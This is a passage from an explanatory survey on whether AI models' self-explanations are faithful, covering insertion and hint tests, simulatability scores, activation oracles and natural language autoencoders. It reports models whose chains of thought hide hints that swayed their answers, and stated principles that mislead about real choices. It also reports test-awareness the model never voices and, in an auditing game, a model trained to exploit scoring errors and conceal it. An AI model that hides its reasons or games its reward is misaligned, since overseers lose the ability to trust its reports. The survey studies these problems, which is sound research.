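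The researchers searched for such words by trying random adjectives and adverbs, as well as insertions from a second model trained for the purpose. In 31 to 59 percent of test cases, depending on the model and dataset, they found an insertion that changed the answer but that the explanation did not mention. A case counted if this happened in just one of up to 32 attempts, so the figure is not the share of explanations that were unfaithful, and more attempts would probably have raised it.

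Atanasova and colleagues also turned explanations into new inputs. For a pair of sentences about people outside a building, a model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given the new pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first sentence implied the second, contradicting its explanation. On e-SNLI, fewer than half of the explanations had a form that the researchers could convert, and about a fifth of those failed the test.

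The insertion test has a loophole. An explanation that repeats the entire input never leaves out the decisive word, so it passes every time. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore also checked whether explanations leave out words that did not matter. They measured the effect of an inserted word by how far it shifted the model's probabilities:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

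Here $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after the insertion. With two possible answers, a word that raises the probability of one from 49 to 51 percent has an effect of 0.02, and a word that raises it from 1 to 49 percent has an effect of 0.48. The original test counts only the word with the smaller effect, because only that word changes which answer is most probable.

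The faithfulness score is the correlation between $d$ and whether the explanation mentions the word. A score of 0 means that a mention tells the reader nothing about the word's effect. The two tests gave very different pictures of Llama 2 70B, the largest model that Siegel and colleagues tested, when it explained its answers afterwards:

| Dataset | Decisive word missing from the explanation | Correlation between effect and mention |
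|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which sentence is absurd?) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations were the most faithful by the original test, but they mentioned most inserted words, including those with little effect. This was probably because the explanations were long and repeated much of the question. A mention was therefore almost no evidence that a word had mattered. On e-SNLI, the correlation was clearly positive and higher than for the two smaller Llama 2 models (0.245 and 0.227).

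Both tests search for the word itself, so they can miss a synonym, and they count a mention even if the explanation makes no sense. Atanasova and colleagues checked some explanations by hand and found no paraphrases in them that their automatic search had missed.

### Hints and biases in a chain of thought

The best-known tests of this kind examine chains of thought rather than explanations written after the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added biases to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the user suggested an answer, and in another, the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt was (A). The biases reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 chains of thought that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

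In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

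These experiments show that a chain of thought can omit a decisive cause, but they do not measure how often post-hoc explanations do.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognize the bias and so should not be expected to report it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the model is concealing its reasons, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were presumably sincere, and their explanations were still wrong.

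Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because they can only assess cases in which the hint changes the answer. A model that ignores every hint gets no score, even if its explanations omit other causes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic stated that it had no viable dedicated test of the faithfulness of the model's reasoning.

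### Predicting the model from its explanation

Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's output, and they don't require a planted cause. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, ran such a test on verbal explanations, with a second language model in place of the human reader. This simulator predicts the first model's answer once from the question alone and once from the question and the explanation. The explanation's contribution is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of predictions.

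An explanation can help a simulator predict a model's answer simply by giving the answer away. Asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, a model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Hase and colleagues say an explanation leaks if the simulator can get the answer from it without seeing the question. By this measure, about 85 percent of the human explanations for one set of common-sense questions leak, as do nearly all of those in e-SNLI.

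Leaking isn't necessarily a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. To prevent it from dominating the score, Hase and colleagues calculate the gain in accuracy separately for the two groups and average the results:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{not leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5 points.

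In this test the simulator still predicts the answer the explanation was written to support, so a persuasive argument can help it whether or not the argument gives the model's real reason. For example, "The lower right lung shows consolidation" would help a simulator guess that the classifier had output "pneumonia", but it would help less in predicting the classifier's output for the same X-ray without the marker.

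Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to related cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms and test results had heart disease. Five predictor models received the original question, the tested model's answer and a related case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They then predicted the tested model's answer to the related case, both with and without its explanation.

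Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the predictors' accuracies with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises their accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it closes 9 of the 30 points between 70 and 100 percent, or 30 percent of the gap.

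All 18 models' explanations helped predictors, with scores from 11.0 to 36.5 percent and absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations contain information about how the models decide, but most of the predictors' errors remained. Random variation in the models' answers does not account for most of these errors. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 percent, and Mayne and colleagues estimate that a predictor with perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have scored 77.8 percent.

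Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related case wrong after reading it. This happened in 6.4 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 7.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 15.1 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

For example, in one of a set of moral dilemmas about a self-driving car, continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar answers and explanations on the same dilemma.

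Averaged over all models, explanations gave 42.8 percent of the possible improvement on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas. The other datasets give little support for the idea that models hide reasons that look bad, which could have explained this gap. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the related case changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed sex, race or age.

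The study covers only yes-or-no questions, and the models had no obvious reason to misreport how they decided. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did have such a reason. They also note that an average gain may not be enough assurance for safety-critical uses. Even if a model's explanations usually help, a doctor could still get a misleading one for a particular patient.

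### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the tests they reviewed measures faithfulness. The tests change the input and compare the model's outputs, so in their view the tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether the outputs fit together. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the calculation that produces the answer may differ from the one that produces the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank note that the two calculations might not even share any weights.

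They also compared the tests on 11 open language models and five tasks. The tests gave different results for the same models and data, so saying that a model "passed a faithfulness test" means little without saying which test.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. If "cough" has a large effect on the diagnosis but hardly any on the explanation, the CC-SHAP score falls. However, CC-SHAP does not check the content of the explanation. An explainer that responded to the marker by writing "consolidation" could score well because the marker affected both the diagnosis and the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures only self-consistency.

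Their objection is strongest when the question is about the model's internal mechanism. But the term "self-consistency" understates what an insertion test can show. When inserting "blue" changes the answer, the researchers have experimental evidence about the model, and they compare the explanation with that evidence. A refused loan applicant who wants to know whether her postcode affected the decision is asking the same kind of question.

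Even then, the experiment may not identify the model's reason, because an inserted word may change the answer by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it rare, and they argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that asking a model for an explanation may change its decision, and that existing tests do not suit models that explain themselves. It also expresses doubt that such explanations reflect introspection, because a model generates them by the same process as the prediction and has no additional information about that process. Researchers can, however, test whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider does not.

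### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outsider cannot get from its inputs and outputs alone. Nisbett and Wilson looked for something similar in people by comparing participants' reports with outsiders' guesses.

Mayne and colleagues made this comparison by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, the predictors scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG with the model's own explanations. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with those of other models.

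This is evidence of privileged access, but the advantage is small. In every family, explanations from other models helped the predictors at least 88 percent as much as the model's own. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually indicate heart disease.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025, revised February 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether training could help models make better use of their access to their own computations. They ran an experiment on a target model, put the result into a short sentence, and trained an explainer model to produce that sentence. The explainer can be a copy of the target or a different model.

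In the hint experiment, the target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the target's answer with and without it. They chose cases so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. The explainer then predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. A prediction counted as exactly right only if both parts were correct.

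| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Exactly right | Right about the answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases. When the answer did change, it named the right new answer 10.3 percent of the time. Some of the improvement from 8.9 to 83.4 percent may come from learning the required answer format. The comparison with Llama is more informative, because both explainers had the same training and only one was a copy of the target.

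Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the target's activations instead of its input. While the target was completing "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, for instance from "France" to "Italy". When Qwen was the target, Qwen was exactly right in 64.0 percent of cases and Llama in 54.1 percent. When Llama was the target, Llama was the better explainer, so the result is not just due to Qwen learning such tasks more easily.

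This is privileged access in Li and colleagues' sense, because a model learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it. But it doesn't show that the model observes its own reasons. The trained copy of Qwen is given the question and could work out its own answer without the hint. That answer would usually match the target's, since the two models are nearly the same. Llama could do this too, but its answer would often differ from the target's.

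Another result from the activation experiment supports this less impressive interpretation. When Li and colleagues withheld the replacement activations from the Qwen explainer, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 percent, still higher than that of Llama, which did receive them. Most of Qwen's success therefore did not depend on reading the target's changed internal state.

The hint experiment also shows little about open-ended reasons. The prompt names the hint and asks about removing it, so the explainer only has to consider one possible cause and answer in a fixed form. A doctor who asks why an X-ray was classified as pneumonia doesn't provide a list of possible causes. The explainer would have to identify the marker without prompting, which Li and colleagues did not train or test it to do. They regard such explanations as a quick complement to experiments on the model and warn that users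 must check them against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Training a model to name the cause

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) went further by requiring the model to find the cause of its answer itself. They tested two versions of Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama 2, on three tasks, including judging whether a short text was positive or negative. They used occlusion, hiding one word at a time, to find the word that mattered most to the model's answer, and based a "pseudo-faithful" explanation on that word. They called it "pseudo-faithful" because nobody knows what a truly faithful explanation would be.

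The researchers used a word from the text to build explanations in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model judges negative, the attribution style names the word "hate", the redaction style repeats the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual style replaces "hate" with a word such as "love". An explanation passes the test if the model's answer changes when the researchers edit the text accordingly.

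Training improved most of the scores. For the larger model on the positive-or-negative task, the share of explanations that passed rose as follows:

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on the correct answers, without explanations, brought no such improvement. The results were less consistent elsewhere. On sentence pairs, the larger model's redaction and counterfactual scores fell slightly.

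The attribution score after training looks low, but the explanations built for training passed only about 30 percent of the time in the attribution style. Often no single word determines the answer, so the format limits how well an explanation can do.

Doi and colleagues also report that the gains carried over from one style of explanation to another. A model trained to name the decisive word became better at blanking it out or replacing it, without practice in either. This suggests that the model learned more than how to phrase one style of explanation. However, all three styles depend on finding the one word that matters most, so the result doesn't show that such a model would explain a diagnosis more truthfully in a paragraph.

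In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) studied explanations written in ordinary sentences. They inserted either a random word or a remark such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into questions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their main score is the phi-CCT, which *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) introduced as a simplified form of Siegel and colleagues' correlation. It depends only on whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the insertion.

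Cheah and colleagues trained the models with labelled examples to say yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer. For insertions of random words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their answers, the same models still tended not to mention the insertion.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. A model could not do well by repeating the whole input, because mentioning everything earns a reward only half the time. With random words, the phi-CCT rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If a model makes both kinds of error equally often,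 a correlation of 0.536 means that it decides correctly whether to mention the insertion about 77 times in 100.

Cheah and colleagues report 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen on remarks about a teacher's or user's opinion. They give the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, so these results need confirmation. The gain is also uncertain because they determined which insertions mattered before the training. The training may have changed the models' answers as well as their explanations, and part of the gain may come from answers that moved closer to the old labels.

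The explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. The researchers found no sign that the models were copying large parts of the question to earn the reward. They did not measure whether people found the new explanations plausible or whether the models still answered the questions as well as before.

Models that learned to disclose influences on their answers carried this over to new sets of questions much better than to new kinds of influence. After training on random inserted words, Llama reached a phi-CCT of 0.178 when tested on remarks about someone's opinion. Training on those remarks did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. A developer who trained an explainer on inserted words therefore could not count on it to mention a hospital's marker.

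## Can a second model put a model's internal state into words?

A model that explains its own answer may not give its real reasons. Researchers can instead record the model's activations while it works on the answer and have a second model describe them. The second model is usually a copy of the first with extra training. Li and colleagues also gave some of their explainers activations, but only to predict the effect of one specified change. Activation oracles answer open questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders describe activations without being asked a question.

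Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a hospital that uses a model only through a company's website cannot apply them.

Suppose the two hospitals replace their X-ray classifier with a language model that reads referral letters, and hospital A's letterhead replaces the marker as the shortcut. The model may cite fever and cough when asked for its reasons. But its activation at the end of the letter may still carry information about the letterhead, which a second model could put into words. This would not prove that the diagnosis depended on the letterhead, because a language model's activations carry a lot of information that doesn't affect a particular answer.

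### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as part of their input. They first run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer, for instance for three tokens. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, three question marks as placeholders and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add one recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

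$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation, $v$ is the recorded one, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 250, the formula shrinks $v$ to length 10 before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a comparable strength. The oracle's remaining layers then run as usual, and it generates an answer. The oracle's prompt never includes the target's input text.

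The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- It answers questions about an assistant's instructions, such as what tone the assistant takes, from activations recorded during a conversation.
- It answers yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, for instance whether a statement is true.
- It receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

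The correct answers used in training come from texts and instructions that the researchers already have, not from experiments on the target. Training therefore rewards the oracle for recovering what the target read, whether or not the target used it. An oracle could do well by reconstructing the input text from the activations (text inversion) and answering from that text alone.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle about things that were not in the text. In one test, 20 versions of a small Google model had each learned to help users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle read their activations while they responded to prompts designed to elicit the word. It named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On three of four tasks involving hidden knowledge or behaviour, oracles matched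 or beat the best of all competing methods, including those that only question the model.

In another test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food. The target then read only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to supply the facts. For the open models, the oracle's accuracy was about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent without training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35 percent. Text inversion cannot explain these answers, since the text contained only a name. But the open models answered more than 80 percent of such questions when asked directly, so asking worked much better than using the oracle when the model was not withholding the facts.

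Oracles also give no useful sign of when they are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess incorrectly and, because training never taught them to express uncertainty, answer even when their confidence is low. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question moved the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When asked to explain a response about bypassing electronic locks, one of these oracles confidently made up a reason involving memorable brand names. These oracles were trained on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

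The question itself can mislead an oracle. For example, if a researcher asks whether the model assumed a user was a Russian speaker, the oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. An oracle also won't report such an assumption unless someone asks about it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted descriptions that did not depend on a question, so they used a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a restricted code and rebuild the input from that code. In an NLA, the input is an activation and the code is English text.

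The first part, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes four or five short passages. The second part, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the passages, without the activation or the original text, and calculates what the activation was. Training tries to make the average squared error small:

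$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Nobody has to know what an activation means to calculate this error, so training can use any text.

Untrained copies of the target model write nonsense when they receive an activation as a token, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many pieces of text and summarizes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stops. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error and a penalty for drifting far from the language it learned in the warm start. The reconstructor trains on the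 same descriptions at the same time.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If predicting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start usually reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

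The NLAs' descriptions also became more informative during training, according to five tests in which the researchers knew what the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test by the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can be used to compare NLAs but not to show that an NLA is needed.

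### What NLAs found in Claude

The case studies give better reasons to use NLAs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a user who had written in English. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

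In another case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit", as though the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended in about half of the attempts, usually to "mouse" or "house". But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might simply have made that word more likely.

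A further experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The user asked for an odd number, but the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference, odd numbers became more common, even though the edit involved no numbers. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Claude's public interface.

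Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such signs in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never mentioned the suspicion in that test. The figure was 26 percent on a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1 percent in real conversations.

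To get these percentages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and count the response if any description refers to a test. The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes anything. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, this method detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the sample mostly missed the few tokens where the model expressed it. They recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions.

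In an auditing game, an automated investigator had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the investigator found the cause 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent with other tools. Because the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, its weights contained the same hidden information. This helps in finding out what a model has learned, but a correct statement may come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation it is describing.

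Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer is itself a black box, which could infer things that the activation does not contain. It also takes a lot of compute, writing about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The explanations also depend on the layer. In the auditing game, explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system, while those from NLAs for a later layer mentioned only individual odd behaviours.

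### How often the details are invented

Anthropic considers the most important limitation to be confabulation, in which a description makes fluent but untrue claims. For example, the descriptions of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read descriptions for themes and check important findings with other methods.

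*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared each claim with the source text.

| NLA released for | Right answers on classification questions | Claims the text contradicts or does not support |
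|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Some of the claims counted as unsupported in the last column, about three quarters of the total, could still be true. A correct statement about what the model expects to come next could count as unsupported, because the text does not contain it. But many claims are wrong. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three names, all wrong.

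A description can be useful despite such errors. A reader of three wrong names still learns that the text is about a person's real name, which is enough to answer many classification questions. The reconstructor can use the same clue.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues later trained NLAs for three open models with the same method and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and measures, so both findings may be correct. Neither finding suggests that better reconstruction alone makes the descriptions more truthful.

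### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from what the training rewards. They imagine an activation described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part helps the reconstructor identify the activation. The second part describes what the activation does, which may not be needed for the reconstruction. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only through its effect on the reconstruction, so a false claim that left the reconstruction unchanged would score just as well.

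The steering experiments seem to contradict this, because changing "reward" to "penalty" altered both the reconstruction and the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word picked out a different activation, and that the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score, showed what this activation did. They are right about the score, but by replying this way, they also concede that an NLA's description can be put to a real test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported each of their case studies with another method and do not treat a high FVE as proof that a description is correct.

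The disagreement matters most for questions that no independent test can settle, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic, compared tests with real use, and steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested. The NLA's reports changed in the expected direction each time, although some differences for realistic prompts were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing only a prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same way. The experiments show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't confirm the verbalizer's interpretation of it as a belief.

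*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the argument on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It counted one account as better than another if the reconstructor's output from it was closer to the real activation. Over 40 conversations, the NLA's account of an activation scored better than accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed a single claim in each account, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored better than these altered versions only 60.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 47.1 to 72.8 percent), so the result could be chance.

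The reconstructor was more sensitive to a harmless rewording than to a false claim, which helps to explain the failure. Changing one claim increased the angle between the real and reconstructed activations by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting the account of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

But Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original account was true. According to Lek and colleagues, the text contradicts or fails to support more than nine in ten claims by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. If the original claim was wrong, the experiment compared two false accounts, and even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer the original, which could explain part of the low score. Denamganaï also tested only claims about the conversation, not about the model's plans or intentions.

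Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which is some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether claims are true. But the pattern was noisy, and they concluded that the reconstructor was only a weak check on any particular claim. Šekrst and Geld add that deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt reconstruction more than deleting one on an unrelated subject, which suggests that claims earn reward for being close to the subject, whether or not they are true.

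### What the verbalizer may be repeating

The warm start is another possible source of error, because Claude's summaries are guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their instructions to Claude deliberately steer it toward particular answers and inevitably introduce unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings also persists through all later training. They can't simply leave out the warm start, because in some early runs without it the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

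Zhang and Turner (2026), as summarized by Lek and colleagues, found that NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but gave explanations that differed in plausibility. So when two NLAs describe the same activation differently, we may not be able to tell from the reconstruction score which one to believe.

The verbalizer may also copy the input. Descriptions are limited to 500 tokens, so they can't reproduce a long text in full, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found whole sentences from the input in some of them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read the activations of 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared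 with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A fairly high FVE is therefore possible without any information about how the model processes the text.

Yet the descriptions can contain more than a weak model infers from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book, using 32 wordings of the prompt. With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B did better when given an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This advantage would be hard to explain if the descriptions only repeated the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a user with a strong model may gain little from the descriptions.

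It is also unclear that NLAs would help a doctor or a loan applicant find out whether a model's answer would have been different without a certain cue. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B questions with a misleading hint, and a judge had to tell from the NLA's description whether the hint had caused the wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the NLA did not help. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the effect of changes to a prompt. This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

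### Attempts to reduce false claims

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed changing the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west with equal probability. If the reconstructor guesses east, the squared error is 0 if the activation points east, 4 if it points west and 2 if it points north or south, which averages to 2. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but the guess "east" still has an error of 0 or 4. The average error therefore remains 2, and the verbalizer gets no reward for providing correct and useful information.

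Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, which it has to remove. If the noisy copy lies halfway between east and north, the description "east or west" is enough for the reconstructor to recover east, so the description now earns a reward. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information, slowed the growth of unsupported claims and produced fewer writing errors than ordinary training. The slower growth is a modest improvement, since most claims are unsupported to begin with. Lek and colleagues also point out that the new reward can still favour a false claim if it helps to predict the activation.

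Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct remedy in November 2026. They took NLAs that had trained for 500 steps and trained them for 50 more, using Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the descriptions with the text and with several possible continuations of it. The added training rewarded accurate claims and penalized false ones. The share of correct claims about the text rose substantially, and most other abilities did not get worse, but the NLAs became less likely to detect a concept that the researchers had added to the activations.

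The timing of the penalty mattered. When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims from the beginning, the NLAs avoided errors by becoming vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA with the penalty wrote only of an "academic event" in a "likely university setting".

The reward also doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state, which matter most to someone investigating the model. Bazzani and Mossing instructed the judge to ignore these claims because no text can confirm or refute them. An NLA could therefore learn to describe a referral letter very accurately and still be unreliable about why the model diagnosed pneumonia.

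For such claims, Šekrst and Geld suggest a test based on the rhyme experiment. A researcher would edit the claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. A failed prediction would be hard to interpret, though. In the original experiment, the rhyme changed as intended only about half the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not tell whether the plan was stored in another layer, spread over several tokens or poorly reconstructed.

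## How are similar past cases found and shown as an explanation?

A case-based explanation shows the real records and outcomes of past patients, whereas a natural language autoencoder may invent details when it describes an activation. How useful the explanation is depends largely on the rule that selects the cases.

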